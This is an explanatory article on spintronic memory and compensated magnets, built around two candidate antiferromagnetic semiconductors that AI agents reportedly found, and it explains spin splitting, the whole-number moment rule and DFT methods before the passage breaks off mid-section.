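# Two candidate materials for spintronic memory found by a team of Claude Opus 5.5 agents

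## What did the AI agents find, and why does computer memory need it?

On 4 October 2026 the researcher Geby Jaff announced two candidate magnets for a future kind of computer memory in Vals AI's *Two Room-Temperature Antiferromagnetic Semiconductor Candidates*. More than 90 AI agents, working with Jaff, found them in three days. An AI agent is a language model that plans, runs software and acts on the results over many steps. One candidate, YBaMnFeO5, is a new design, a compound of yttrium, barium, manganese, iron and oxygen. As far as Jaff and the agents could find, nobody has made it. The other, KV[Cr(CN)6], is a chemical relative of the pigment Prussian blue, and chemists first made it in 1999.

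The agents' calculations give both crystals the same unusual combination of properties. The magnetism of their atoms cancels exactly, so each crystal as a whole has none. Yet they sort electrons by spin, which ordinarily only magnets like those on a fridge door do, and they keep their magnetic order at room temperature. So far these are mostly predictions. Actu Alt Plus' *Semi-conducteurs magnétiques* (2026), a French news account from the same week, reports that no laboratory measurement has yet confirmed the properties the search targeted. The 1999 compound, however, is known to keep its magnetic order up to 103 °C. Jaff published the calculations and code with a list of known caveats.

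Vals AI's usual work is testing AI models, not materials science. One of its founders, Krishnan (2026), argued in *Series A* that models now master old tests within months while comparatively little money goes into measuring them. The agents ran on Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had announced twelve days earlier, on 22 September (*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). Anthropic reported that one early tester had used the model to migrate 680,000 lines of code in less than a day.

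### Spin and magnetic moment

Every electron has a quantum property called spin, which makes it a tiny magnet. Along any chosen axis, the spin points either up or down. Scientific American's *How strange new ‘altermagnets’ could rewrite physics* notes that electrons are, as far as anyone knows, infinitely small, so the usual picture of a small rotating ball of charge isn't literally true. Magnetism in bulk matter is also a quantum effect. Niels Bohr and Hendrika Johanna van Leeuwen independently proved, before modern quantum theory existed, that classical physics cannot account for it.

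The unit for these tiny magnets is the Bohr magneton, eħ/2m, where e is the size of the electron's charge, m is its mass and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. The spin of one electron contributes almost exactly one Bohr magneton. Most electrons in a solid pair off, one with spin up and one with spin down, so their contributions cancel. But atoms of metals such as manganese and iron often have unpaired electrons. A manganese atom that has lost two electrons can have five unpaired electrons with the same spin, which give it a magnetic moment of about five Bohr magnetons.

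A crystal is a small unit of atoms, repeated. The unit's net magnetic moment is the sum of its atoms' moments, with up counted as plus and down as minus. If a unit has two such manganese atoms, its net moment is about 5 + 5 = 10 Bohr magnetons when their moments point the same way and 5 − 5 = 0 when they point opposite ways.

The kind of crystal that adds up to ten is a ferromagnet. Its atomic moments all point the same way and together produce a field that reaches outside the material, which is why a fridge magnet sticks to the door. The kind that adds up to zero is an antiferromagnet, and it would not pick up a paper clip. The French physicist Louis Néel predicted antiferromagnets in the 1930s. He reasoned that exchange interactions, the quantum forces between the spins of neighbouring atoms, could make those spins point in opposite directions as well as line them up. Experiments confirmed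 his prediction, and he received the Nobel Prize in 1970. According to Scientific American, he said in his Nobel lecture that the materials were extremely interesting in theory but had no apparent use, because they had no magnetisation.

### How disks and memory chips read spin

Spin became useful to computing through its effect on electrical resistance. When a current passes through a ferromagnet, the electrons' spins tend to line up with the magnet, which makes the current spin-polarised. In the late 1980s Peter Grünberg and Albert Fert, working separately, sent currents through devices with two parallel ferromagnetic layers. Electrons polarised by one layer pass through the other more easily if the layers' magnetic moments point the same way than if they point in opposite directions. A small magnetic field can turn the moments of one layer and so change the resistance of the whole device.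 The discovery of this effect, called giant magnetoresistance, won them the 2007 Nobel Prize in Physics and started the field of spintronics, which uses the spin of electrons as well as their charge.

A hard drive stores each bit as the direction of magnetisation in a tiny patch of ferromagnet. The read head that passes over the patches contains a layered device of the Grünberg and Fert type. One layer keeps a fixed direction, while the other turns with the magnetic field from the patch underneath. This raises or lowers the device's resistance, which the drive's electronics read as a 1 or a 0. IBM began using these heads in its drives in the 1990s. Because the heads could detect much weaker fields, manufacturers could make the patches smaller, and disk capacity grew a thousandfold.

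Magnetic random-access memory (MRAM) uses the same principle inside a chip. Each bit is stored in a magnetic tunnel junction, which has two ferromagnetic layers separated by an insulating film so thin that electrons can cross it by quantum tunnelling. The junction's resistance is low when the two layers are magnetised in the same direction and high when they are magnetised in opposite directions, so the chip can read the bit by sending a small current through the junction. The magnetisation doesn't change when the power goes off, so MRAM keeps its data, while a computer's ordinary working memory loses its data. MRAM is still a niche product, used in specialised chips for cars, appliances and smartwatches.

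A disk drive's head reads each bit by detecting the magnetic field that leaks out of it. An MRAM chip instead measures the resistance of the junction directly, so the leaked field is of no use for reading the bit.

### What ferromagnets cost, and why antiferromagnets did not replace them

That leaked field, called a stray field, also reaches neighbouring bits and can disturb them. For a magnet of given strength, the field falls off roughly with the cube of the distance, so halving the distance between two such bits makes the field of each at the other about eight times as strong. This makes ferromagnetic bits hard to pack densely. In *Luttinger compensated bipolarized magnetic semiconductor*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) name stray fields as a key disadvantage of ferromagnetic semiconductors. They add that ferromagnetic domains, the regions in which all the moments point one way, are slow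 to reverse. Vals AI notes that switching them also takes a lot of power.

Antiferromagnets have no stray field, which suits them to densely packed circuits, according to Nanowerk's *Generative AI predicts antiferromagnets for ultrafast spintronics* (2025). The University of Tokyo's *Evidence for Weyl fermions* reports that they are also stable against outside stray fields that might disrupt a present-day device.

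The gain in speed is larger still. The spins of an antiferromagnet can turn about a thousand times faster than those of a ferromagnet, which might allow memory to run at terahertz frequencies (trillions of cycles a second) instead of today's gigahertz (billions). The difference comes from the exchange interaction. In a ferromagnet, all the moments can turn together without changing their angles to one another, so exchange doesn't speed them up. Their speed depends instead on much weaker forces that tie them to particular directions in the crystal. An antiferromagnet has two sets of atoms, called sublattices. The moments within each set point the same way, opposite to those in the other set. Turning them tilts the two sets slightly out of exact opposition, and the strong exchange force then drives the motion. The factor of a thousand applies only to the spins, and a working memory would also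 need wires and circuits that can keep up.

Data stored in an ordinary antiferromagnet is hard to read out. Every atom that points up has a counterpart in equivalent surroundings that points down, so for each state that a spin-up electron can occupy, there is a spin-down state at the same energy. A current that passes through comes out half spin-up and half spin-down, which leaves no spin imbalance for a second magnetic layer to let through or block.

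Symmetry leads to the same conclusion. Reverse every moment in a simple up-down-up-down row and the result is down-up-down-up, which is the old row moved along by one atom. If a device stored 1 as the original pattern and 0 as the reversed one, its resistance would be the same for both. (Writing is awkward as well, because an outside magnetic field has no net moment to pull on.)

The rule has exceptions. The University of Tokyo group studied two antiferromagnets, a manganese-tin compound and a manganese-germanium compound. Both produce an anomalous Hall effect, a sideways voltage that physicists long associated with ferromagnets. Their magnetic moments do not lie along a single line, so the argument about the up-down row does not apply. But both are semimetals, which have no band gap, and this makes them unsuitable for some purposes.

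### Why a band gap matters

Electrons in a crystal can only have energies within certain ranges, called bands. In a metal, the highest occupied band is only partly full, so electrons can move freely and carry current. In a semiconductor or an insulator, electrons fill one band completely, and a range of energies that no electron can have, called the band gap, separates it from the next, empty band. Semiconductors and insulators differ mostly in the size of this gap. A semiconductor's gap is small enough for the material to be useful in electronics. Silicon's is about 1.1 electronvolts (eV), where one electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in crossing a voltage of one volt.

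A pure semiconductor conducts poorly, so manufacturers dope it, replacing a few of its atoms with others that bring an extra electron or leave one missing. Extra electrons settle at the bottom of the upper band, while missing ones leave holes at the top of the lower band, and these holes move through the crystal like positive charges. A transistor turns the current carried by these electrons or holes on and off, which is very hard to do in a metal. A magnet that is also a semiconductor could in principle both switch a current this way and sort its spins.

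Since the moving charges gather at the edges of the gap, the sorting has to work there. Vals AI uses the term "spin window" for the slice of energy at the edge of the gap in which every available electron state has the same spin. The window has to be wide compared with the energy of random thermal motion, which at room temperature is about 26 thousandths of an electronvolt (26 meV). A window several times that wide works well, because the chance that an electron occupies a given state falls by a factor of about 2.7 for every 26 meV above the band edge. At 260 meV the chance is some 22,000 times lower than at the edge, so with a window that wide hardly any electrons would reach states of the wrong spin.

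This combination is rare in nature. Guo and colleagues note that ferromagnets are more often metals than insulators, and that the many proposed ferromagnetic semiconductors lose their magnetic order at fairly low temperatures. Antiferromagnets are usually insulators, and their order tends to survive to high temperatures, so it was natural to look for a material with an antiferromagnet's zero moment, gap and robust order, but with electrons sorted by spin as in a ferromagnet.

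### The wish list

Guo and colleagues came close in theory. They predicted that two simple cyanides, Mn(CN)2 and Co(CN)2, would be Luttinger-compensated magnets, in which the magnetic moments of opposite sublattices cancel although no crystal symmetry relates them. In their calculations, both compounds had zero net moment and completely split spin-up and spin-down energies. The two edges of the gap also had opposite spins, so doping with electrons would give a current of only one spin, and doping with holes would give a current of only the other. Either kind of doping would add very little magnetic moment.

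The cyanides are magnetically ordered only at low temperatures. Every magnet has an ordering temperature, above which heat destroys the regular arrangement of its moments. The calculated value is 210 K (−63 °C) for Mn(CN)2 and 75 K (−198 °C) for Co(CN)2. Actu Alt Plus notes that even a household freezer, at −18 °C, would be too warm for either. Guo and colleagues closed by calling for compounds of the same type that stay ordered above room temperature, have a gap in the semiconductor range, and are preferably non-toxic. According to the French site, Vals AI cites their work as the source of its goal.

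| Requirement | Typical ferromagnet | Ordinary antiferromagnet | Mn(CN)2, calculated | Co(CN)2, calculated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero net moment | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Electrons sorted by spin | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Band gap | Usually none | Usually present | 3.89 eV | 2.4 eV |
| Magnetic order above room temperature | Common in metals, rare in semiconductors | Often | No, 210 K | No, 75 K |

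A memory material needs to stay magnetically ordered well above room temperature, which is about 293 K. A working chip runs warmer than the room around it, and the moments in a magnet gradually fall out of alignment as it warms towards its ordering temperature. A material that lost its order at 300 K would therefore be useless for memory, even though it is ordered at room temperature.

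## How can a magnet with no net moment sort electrons by spin?

An ordinary antiferromagnet cannot sort electrons by spin because the atoms with up moments are equivalent to those with down moments. If the atoms differ, sorting becomes possible, but symmetry no longer makes their moments cancel. In a Luttinger-compensated magnet, the band gap makes them cancel by restricting the net moment to a whole number of Bohr magnetons, in this case zero.

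### When the two spins must have the same energy

An electron moves through a crystal as a wave. Its momentum k gives the wave's direction and wavelength, and each band is a curve of energy against k. In a magnet, spin-up and spin-down electrons can follow separate curves. The spin splitting is the difference between them at the same momentum:

Δ(k) = E↑(k) − E↓(k)

A symmetry of a crystal is a movement, such as a shift or a rotation, that puts every atom where an identical atom was. Some of these movements swap the up sublattice with the down one. In *Spin splitting without symmetry*, Jang and Rhee (2026) work out how each kind of swap affects Δ.

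A shift leaves an electron's momentum unchanged. If a shift carries the up atoms onto the down atoms, as in a simple up-down-up-down row, spin-up and spin-down electrons with the same momentum must have the same energy, so Δ is zero everywhere. Inversion, which moves every atom to the opposite side of a central point, reverses the momentum. But reversing an electron's momentum in such a crystal doesn't change its energy, so Δ is also zero if inversion carries the up atoms onto the down atoms.

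If only a rotation or mirror reflection swaps the sublattices, the magnet is called an altermagnet. The rotation or reflection also changes most momenta, so a spin-up electron travelling in one direction must have the same energy as a spin-down electron travelling in another, perhaps at right angles to it. Two electrons with opposite spins travelling in the same direction can therefore have different energies. If no symmetry operation swaps the sublattices, the spin-up and spin-down energies need not be related.

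Losing the symmetry permits a splitting but doesn't determine its size, which depends on how different the surroundings of the up and down atoms are. Jang and Rhee tested this by calculating the bands of a manganese oxide in which no symmetry relates the up and down atoms, and found a splitting throughout the range of momenta. When they moved the oxygen atoms so that inversion swapped the two manganese sites, the splitting shrank about a hundredfold. Vals AI names two ways to make the surroundings differ: using different elements for the up and down atoms, or putting the same element in two kinds of site.

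### Why the moments still cancel

Most magnets with two unlike, opposed sublattices are ferrimagnets, in which some moment is left over. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Two-dimensional fully-compensated Ferrimagnetism*, use electron counting to explain how the remainder can be exactly zero. Each band has room for one electron of each spin per repeating unit of the crystal. In a cold semiconductor or insulator every band is either full or empty, so the number of spin-up electrons per unit, N↑, is a whole number, and so is the number of spin-down electrons, N↓. The net spin moment, in Bohr magnetons, is

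M = N↑ − N↓

This can be 0, 1 or 2, but it can't be 0.03. If the atoms' moments nearly cancel, they must cancel exactly.

The smallest possible change in M from zero is 2, because turning one spin-down electron into a spin-up electron lowers N↓ by one and raises N↑ by one. The electron would also have to cross the band gap. Pressure, strain or an electric field can shift the bands, but M stays at zero as long as the gap stays open. Liu and colleagues calculated the effect of an electric field on a double layer of chromium triiodide, an ordinary antiferromagnet. A field of 0.08 volts per ångström (a tenth of a nanometre) made the two layers inequivalent and split the bands by spin, but the net moment stayed at zero.

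The argument also covers half-metals, which conduct with electrons of one spin and have a band gap for the other. The total number of electrons and the number with the gapped spin are both whole numbers, so the number with the conducting spin must be whole too. The argument fails in an ordinary metal because both spins conduct, as *Two-Dimensional Magnetic Materials from Ferromagnetism to Altermagnetism* (2026) points out.

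Counting full bands treats the electrons as independent, but they repel one another. A theorem that Joaquin Luttinger published in 1960 extends the result to interacting electrons, and "Luttinger-compensated" ferrimagnets are named after him. In *A Punch line*, a draft journal editorial, Mazin (2022) described them as an interesting and largely overlooked class.

The total magnetic moment of a half-metal has to be a whole number of Bohr magnetons, but the moments of its individual atoms do not. *Geometric Spin Degeneracy in Spin-Orbit-Free Compensated Magnets* (Lee, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports calculated moments for Mn3Ga, a half-metal made of manganese and gallium. One manganese atom has a moment of −2.880 Bohr magnetons, the other two have +1.457 each, and the gallium has −0.041. The sum is −0.007, which is zero within the accuracy of the calculation. An empirical rule for this family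 of alloys also gives zero, because it sets the moment equal to the number of valence electrons minus 24, and Mn3Ga has 24.

### How altermagnets differ

Symmetry makes the moments in an altermagnet cancel, so the cancellation doesn't require a band gap or a particular number of electrons. *Fully Compensated Lines in Ferrimagnets* (2026) notes that symmetry preserves this cancellation at all temperatures.

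The drawback is that the sorting depends on which way the electrons travel. Every spin-up state has a spin-down partner at the same energy with a different direction of travel, so the two spins have equally many states at each energy. An altermagnet therefore has no spin window, though it can still carry a spin-polarised current along suitable directions. The splitting also tends to be small. Guo and colleagues wrote in the preprint of their paper that theorists had predicted more than 200 altermagnets, very few of them with a large splitting.

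| | Ordinary antiferromagnet | Altermagnet | Luttinger-compensated magnet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Movement that swaps up and down atoms | Shift or inversion | Rotation or mirror | None |
| Reason for zero moment | Symmetry | Symmetry | Whole-number rule |
| Spin splitting | None | Changes sign with direction | Can keep one sign in all directions |
| Spin window | No | No | Possible |
| Zero moment when warm | Yes | Yes | Only approximately |

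A Luttinger-compensated magnet doesn't automatically have a spin window. Lee and colleagues show that a zero net moment makes it likely that the two spins have equal energies at some momenta, at least where the magnetism is weak compared with the spacing of the bands. In Mn3Ga, they found such points more than 3 eV below the electrons that carry the current, too far away to affect it. In a semiconductor, the spin window depends on the bands at the edges of the gap, which have to be calculated for each material.

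### Guo and colleagues' two cyanides

In Mn(CN)2, each cyanide group (a carbon atom bonded to a nitrogen atom) links two manganese atoms in a straight line. The repeating unit is a cube 5.75 ångströms wide containing two manganese atoms. Four carbon atoms surround one of them and four nitrogen atoms surround the other, in both cases at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. Not counting shifts of the whole crystal, there are 24 symmetry operations, and none of them swaps the two manganese atoms. Co(CN)2 has the same structure, with a cube 6.04 ångströms wide.

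The magnetism comes from the metal atoms' d electrons, which occupy five orbitals. Each manganese atom has five d electrons, all with the same spin, and the two atoms point in opposite directions, so the total is 5 − 5 = 0. Each cobalt atom has seven d electrons, five with one spin and two with the other, which leaves three unpaired and a total of 3 − 3 = 0. Carbon and nitrogen bond differently to the metal, so the two metal atoms' moments need not match exactly, but the total must still be zero under the whole-number rule. Guo and colleagues found that this opposed arrangement had lower energy than one with both atoms pointing the same way, in both compounds and at every strength of electron repulsion they assumed.

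In both compounds, spin-up and spin-down states in the conduction band (the empty band above the gap) differ in energy by more than 500 meV. Because the two edges of the gap have opposite spins, a transistor made from either compound could switch between spin-up and spin-down current when the voltage on its control electrode changes sign.

Both compounds lose their magnetic order well below room temperature. But Guo and colleagues calculated that compressing Mn(CN)2 by 2% would raise its ordering temperature from 210 K to 500 K. If 2% matters that much, a small error in the calculated distance between atoms would also change the predicted temperature considerably.

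Guo and colleagues give a rule for choosing other metals. The atoms around a metal atom split its five d orbitals into a group of two and a group of three, with different energies. In a tetrahedron the group of two is lower. In an octahedron, where the metal has six neighbours, the group of three is lower. Electrons that only partly fill a group can have an orbital moment, which comes from their motion around the nucleus. The whole-number rule does not cover that moment, and by Guo and colleagues' reasoning the material should also be a metal. So the electrons of each spin should either fill a group or leave it empty, with as many spins unpaired as possible. This gives 2, 5 or 7 d electrons in a tetrahedron and 3, 5 or 8 in an octahedron. (Vanadium and chromium in KV[Cr(CN)6] have three each, in octahedra.)

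The rule worked for the other cyanides they tried. Versions with vanadium, chromium, iron or nickel, which have the wrong counts, had moments that were not exactly zero. Titanium has the right count, two, but its calculated vibrations showed that the crystal would be unstable. Still, the rule is only a guide. Many real compounds with partly filled groups are insulators, because the crystal distorts or repulsion between the electrons keeps them in place.

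### How wide the spin window has to be

Suppose the spin window has width W, measured from the edge of the gap to the first states of the other spin, and the thermal energy is kT, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. In a lightly doped semiconductor whose two spin bands have the same shape, the ratio of wrong-spin to right-spin electrons is

exp(−W/kT)

For a window of 100 meV at room temperature, this is exp(−100/26), or about 2%. In a chip running at 85 °C, the thermal energy is about 31 meV, so the sorting is somewhat worse.

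| Width of spin window | Wrong-spin electrons per right-spin electron, room temperature | Same ratio at 85 °C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 meV | 15% | 20% |
| 100 meV | 2% | 4% |
| 260 meV | 0.005% | 0.02% |

The shape of the bands matters too. If the wrong-spin band has eight times as many states near its edge, the 2% becomes about 17%. With a wide window of 260 meV, the same factor gives only 0.04%. Heavy doping is a separate problem, because the added electrons fill the lowest states and can start to fill wrong-spin states even in a cold crystal. Electrons and holes each need their own window.

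These figures assume that the atoms stay still and their moments point exactly up or down. Shentu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Temperature Magnetism and Longitudinal Spin Transport in Compensated Half-Metal Ferrimagnets*, calculated the effect of heat on Mn3Al, a close relative of Mn3Ga. At absolute zero, all of its current has one spin. At 300 K, with the atoms' vibrations included, the spin polarisation is somewhat over 70%, so about one electron in seven has the opposite spin. Mn3Al is a half-metal, so the figure doesn't apply directly to a semiconductor.

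### What upsets the balance

The whole-number rule holds exactly only for a perfect crystal at absolute zero without spin-orbit coupling, the interaction between an electron's spin and its own motion. Spin-orbit coupling mixes the two spins, so N↑ and N↓ are no longer exact whole numbers. It can also tilt the atoms' moments slightly. In haematite, an antiferromagnetic iron oxide, the tilt leaves a net moment of about 0.002 Bohr magnetons (Şaşıoğlu, 2009, *Non-zero macroscopic magnetization in half-metallic antiferromagnets at finite temperatures*).

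Heat has a larger effect. As a magnet warms, its atomic moments fluctuate more and each sublattice's average moment shrinks. The two averages shrink at the same rate in an ordinary antiferromagnet, but when the sublattices differ, the exchange forces within them differ too, so their moments generally shrink at different rates and no longer cancel. Şaşıoğlu calculated this effect for three compounds of chromium and manganese with phosphorus, arsenic or antimony. In the arsenic compound, exchange among the chromium atoms is more than six times as strong as among the manganese atoms, so the manganese sublattice weakens first. The calculated net moments of the three compounds are 0.006 to 0.01 Bohr magnetons around room temperature and peak at 0.1 to 0.16 at about 80% of the ordering temperature.

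The room-temperature figure is so low partly because the compounds' ordering temperatures in that calculation were above 2,500 K. KV[Cr(CN)6] has an ordering temperature of 376 K. Room temperature is 78% of that, close to the fraction at which Şaşıoğlu's imbalance peaked. The size of its own imbalance depends on how much the exchange within its vanadium sublattice differs from the exchange within its chromium sublattice.

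For Mn3Al, Shentu and colleagues calculated a moment of 0.061 Bohr magnetons at 300 K, while an earlier experiment measured 0.11 ± 0.04. The calculated magnetisation is still about a hundred times weaker than that of CoFeB, the cobalt-iron-boron alloy common in magnetic tunnel junctions. This may well be weak enough for dense memory, since a stray field is proportional to the magnetisation. Shentu and colleagues count the small moment as an advantage over altermagnets, because an external magnetic field can act on it.

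Doping also breaks the whole-number rule, but only slightly. Inside the spin window every added electron has the same spin, so the net moment per repeating unit, in Bohr magnetons, equals the number of electrons added to it. A fairly typical doping level of 10^18 electrons per cubic centimetre would give Mn(CN)2 about 0.0002 Bohr magnetons per unit, even less than the moment produced by the tilt in haematite.

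The effect of defects is harder to estimate. If a few up and down atoms of different elements trade places, the local moments no longer cancel in the same way, and states of the wrong spin may appear inside the window. Şaşıoğlu warns that such swaps lower both the spin polarisation and the ordering temperature. The sorting in Mn(CN)2 relies on every cyanide group pointing the right way round. If the groups pointed at random, both manganese atoms would have the same surroundings on average, and most of the spin splitting would disappear.

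### Earlier compensated magnets

In 1995 van Leuken and de Groot proposed half-metals whose moments cancel, and called them half-metallic antiferromagnets. Akai and Ogura (2006), in *Half-metallic diluted antiferromagnetic semiconductors*, calculated that adding pairs of magnetic metals to ordinary semiconductors, either vanadium with cobalt or iron with chromium, could also produce such materials.

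Akai's group later concluded that the two metals should have ten d electrons between them. An atom has five d orbitals, so four d electrons can all be unpaired, with their spins pointing the same way. With six, five spins point one way and one points the other, which also leaves four unpaired. Chromium and iron are such a pair, and their moments cancel when they point in opposite directions. Vanadium and cobalt, with three and seven d electrons, cancel in the same way.

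He, Zhou and colleagues (2013), in *Half-Semiconductor antiferromagnets and Spin-Gapless-Semiconductor antiferromagnets*, applied the idea to semiconductors. They calculated nine arrangements of iron and chromium atoms placed in holes in a single-layer sheet of boron nitride. All nine had zero net moment, and eight had a gap of 0.32 to 1.06 eV with the same spin at both edges of the gap. But the ninth, whose gap nearly closes, was the most stable. Iron and chromium have six and four d electrons here, so these sheets also show that a compensated semiconductor can break Guo and colleagues' rule.

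Measurements are scarcer. The closest precedent for a semiconductor is VNbRuAl, an alloy of vanadium, niobium, ruthenium and aluminium. Nag, Rani and colleagues made it and reported in *Bipolar magnetic semiconducting behavior in VNbRuAl* (2021) that it had almost no magnetisation, a high ordering temperature and semiconductor-like electrical behaviour. In their calculations, the two edges of the gap had opposite spins. The voltage that the alloy produces when one end is hotter than the other is consistent with this, but it is indirect evidence. They also found with X-rays that some atoms were out of place, and in the calculations this disorder was the main cause of the combination of properties.

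*A new type of half-metallic fully compensated ferrimagnet* (Semboshi, Umetsu and colleagues, 2022) describes a compound of chromium, iron and sulphur chosen using the ten-electron rule. The team made it by heating the powdered elements at 1,253 K for a day and quenching the product in water. It stayed magnetically ordered up to about 510 K, and its magnetisation stayed below 0.09 Bohr magnetons per formula unit even in a strong field. They calculated that it was a half-metal but did not measure the spin of its conducting electrons. Its magnetisation also passed through zero at about 190 K, whereas the whole-number rule implies that it should be exactly zero at absolute zero. The magnetisation of an ordinary ferrimagnet can also pass through zero, at the temperature where its two unequal sublattices balance.

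Four years later, purer samples made by the same group weakened the case. Yin, Miyakawa and colleagues (2026), in *Fully Compensated Ferrimagnetic Properties of (Cr,Fe)S Compound with a Pyrrhotite-Type Structure*, found that about one metal site in eight was empty. Magnetisation crossed zero near 200 K in samples quenched from 1,323 K, and near 90 K in samples quenched from 1,423 K. They attributed the difference to how regularly the empty sites were arranged. For an idealised crystal with this structure, they calculated a net moment of 3.54 Bohr magnetons per formula unit, far from zero.

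Three known oxides listed in *Spin Space Symmetry Without Spin Space Groups* (2026) look like cleaner examples. The measured magnetic structures of LaMn2SbO6, CaFe2O4 and Mn2Mo3O8 have zero net moment, although their symmetry would allow one. But a zero moment alone doesn't show that a material is a Luttinger-compensated magnet, because ordinary antiferromagnets have zero net moment too. When *Unconventional compensated magnetic material LaMn2SbO6* (2025) proposed that oxide as a member of the class, no experiment had yet confirmed that the class exists. According to *Two-Dimensional Magnetic Materials from Ferromagnetism to Altermagnetism*, such an experiment would need to show opposed sublattices, cancelling moments and the predicted bands, all in the same form of the material.

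## How do the calculations predict a band gap and an ordering temperature?

A spin window and a whole-number moment both depend on a material's bands, which researchers calculate with density functional theory (DFT). DFT is the standard quantum-mechanical method for computing a crystal's energy and electronic structure from its atoms. Researchers get an ordering temperature indirectly, by putting DFT energies into a much simpler model of a magnet.

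### What DFT computes

Nobody can solve the equations of quantum mechanics exactly for all the electrons in a crystal. The repeating unit of Mn(CN)2 alone has 102 electrons, and the wave that describes them jointly depends on 306 coordinates, three for each electron. In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that the lowest possible energy depends only on the electron density, which gives the amount of electron charge at each point in space and so depends on just three coordinates.

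Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham turned this into a practical procedure a year later. It treats the electrons as independent, each moving in the electric field of the nuclei and of the total electron density, with a correction for what this picture leaves out. A program starts with a guessed density, calculates the electrons' states, adds those states up into a new density and repeats until the density stops changing. It then outputs the crystal's total energy and a set of bands for each spin.

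This correction is called the exchange-correlation functional. Its exact form is unknown, so the accuracy of DFT depends largely on the approximation used. A common one, PBE, estimates the correction from the electron density at each point and how steeply the density changes there.

PBE describes magnetic oxides and cyanides poorly because of an error called self-interaction. It calculates the repulsion on each electron from the total electron density, which includes that electron's own charge. An exact functional would cancel this self-repulsion, but PBE cancels only part of it. The remaining repulsion pushes electrons to spread out, and it is largest for electrons packed tightly around one atom, such as the d electrons of manganese or iron. PBE therefore makes band gaps too small or closes them altogether. For example, it predicts that iron monoxide, an insulator, is a metal. If PBE wrongly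 closed the gap in a compensated magnet, the whole-number rule would no longer apply in the calculation, so the calculated net moment could also be wrong.

### What U and HSE06 add

PBE+U adds an energy penalty for d orbitals that are only partly filled. In its simplest form the penalty is

E = (U/2) × the sum of n(1 − n) over all d orbitals

Here n is the fraction of an electron in an orbital of one spin, and U is an energy that represents the repulsion between d electrons on the same atom. The penalty is zero for an empty or full orbital and greatest for a half-filled one. Guo and colleagues used U = 4 eV to calculate their band gaps and ordering temperatures, so the penalty for a half-filled orbital is 0.5 eV. The term also lowers the energy of full d orbitals by U/2, or 2 eV here, and raises that of empty ones by the same amount, which widens the gap between them. The gap of the whole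 crystal widens less if one of its edges consists mainly of oxygen, carbon or nitrogen states.

Researchers have to choose a value of U for each metal. *Near-room-temperature antiferromagnetism in Janus FeXF (X = O, S) monolayers* (2025), a computational study of single-layer iron compounds, used a value of 4 eV from earlier work. Other groups calculate U by shifting the energy of the d orbitals slightly and seeing how many electrons move in or out.

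HSE06 corrects the error without a U. It replaces a quarter of PBE's exchange energy at short distances with exact exchange, which is calculated from the electrons' wave functions and contains no self-repulsion. The correction applies to every electron, including those of oxygen and cyanide. However, HSE06 requires a lot of computation. *Evaluating SCAN and r2SCAN meta-GGA functionals for predicting transition temperatures* (Rezaei, Alaei and Oganov, 2025) reports that it required too much for antiferromagnetic crystals that needed more than four magnetic atoms in the calculation.

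Vals AI's agents used both methods, and Jaff reported the band gaps and spin windows from HSE06 because it is usually more accurate. In PBE+U, a spin window is particularly sensitive to U because the states at its two ends may belong to different metals, and a poor choice of U for one metal would shift its states but not the other's. The FeXF study similarly used PBE+U for the magnetism and HSE06 for the band gaps. Guo and colleagues calculated their gaps with PBE+U, so those gaps aren't strictly comparable with Vals AI's.

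### From a list of atoms to a stable crystal

A calculation on a new compound starts with a guess at where the atoms are. The program computes the force on each atom, moves the atoms accordingly and repeats. Guo and colleagues stopped when every force was below 0.01 eV per ångström.

This step, called relaxation, can change the predicted magnetism considerably. Mosleh and Alaei (2023), in *Benchmarking density functional theory on the prediction of antiferromagnetic transition temperatures*, calculated the ordering temperature of manganese monoxide as 38 K using the measured crystal structure and 101 K after relaxation, compared with a true value of 117 K. For manganese telluride, relaxation made the result worse, lowering it from 265 K to 213 K, compared with a true value of 310 K. A compound nobody has made has no measured structure, so the calculation has to use the relaxed one.

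The next step is to find which way the moments point. DFT tends to settle into an arrangement close to the one it starts from, so researchers set up several arrangements and compare their energies. *Benchmark for ab initio prediction of magnetic structures* (2020) argues that finding all the stable arrangements requires an exhaustive list of physically reasonable ones. A repeating unit that is too small can exclude the right arrangement. Some of Rezaei and colleagues' calculations, with only two to four magnetic atoms in the unit, misidentified known antiferromagnets as ferromagnets.

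Guo and colleagues compared only the parallel and opposed arrangements. These are the only two possible when the moments lie along a single line and the repeating unit has two magnetic atoms, but a larger unit allows more. The cyanide groups in Mn(CN)2 link the manganese atoms into two separate, interlocking networks. Reversing every moment in one network of the opposed arrangement would still leave opposite moments at the two ends of each cyanide group. But a shift by one cube edge would then carry up atoms onto down atoms, making the crystal an ordinary antiferromagnet with no spin splitting. Only the exchange between the networks, which is probably weaker than the exchange within them, determines whether this arrangement or the original opposed one has the lower energy.

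Moments may also not lie along a single line. In one form of manganese dioxide, they turn from layer to layer in a helix. Meinert (2026), in *Néel temperature and helical spin order of altermagnetic RuO2*, reproduced this helix in calculations and traced it to competing exchange forces. These forces favour opposite moments on neighbours both within a sublattice and between sublattices, but no up-and-down pattern can make every such pair opposite.

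One test of a crystal's stability is how it vibrates. If moving a group of atoms slightly raises the energy, the atoms spring back and vibrate. If it lowers the energy, they keep moving and the crystal changes into a different structure. The square of the vibration frequency is proportional to the stiffness of the force pulling the atoms back. When the energy falls, this stiffness is negative, so the frequency is imaginary. Guo and colleagues found no imaginary frequencies for Mn(CN)2 or Co(CN)2.

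A crystal can pass this test and still be unstable against breaking up into other compounds. To check, researchers calculate the energies of its known competitors and find the mixture of them that has the same overall composition and the lowest energy. The lowest energies available at each composition form a boundary called the convex hull. The energy above the hull is

E(above hull) = E(compound) − E(best competing mixture)

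usually given per atom. A positive value means that breaking up would release energy. That doesn't make the compound impossible to produce, since diamond is less stable than graphite at ordinary pressure and lasts indefinitely. Nanowerk describes a search that combined this check with magnetic comparisons and reduced about 2,000 computer-generated structures to three antiferromagnetic semiconductors. Guo and colleagues report the vibration test for their cyanides but no comparison with competing compounds.

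### From exchange strength to ordering temperature

The simpler model of a magnet is the Heisenberg model, which reduces each magnetic atom to an arrow of length S that can point in any direction. S is half the number of unpaired electrons, so it is 5/2 for manganese in Mn(CN)2 and 3/2 for cobalt in Co(CN)2. In the form Guo and colleagues used, the energy is

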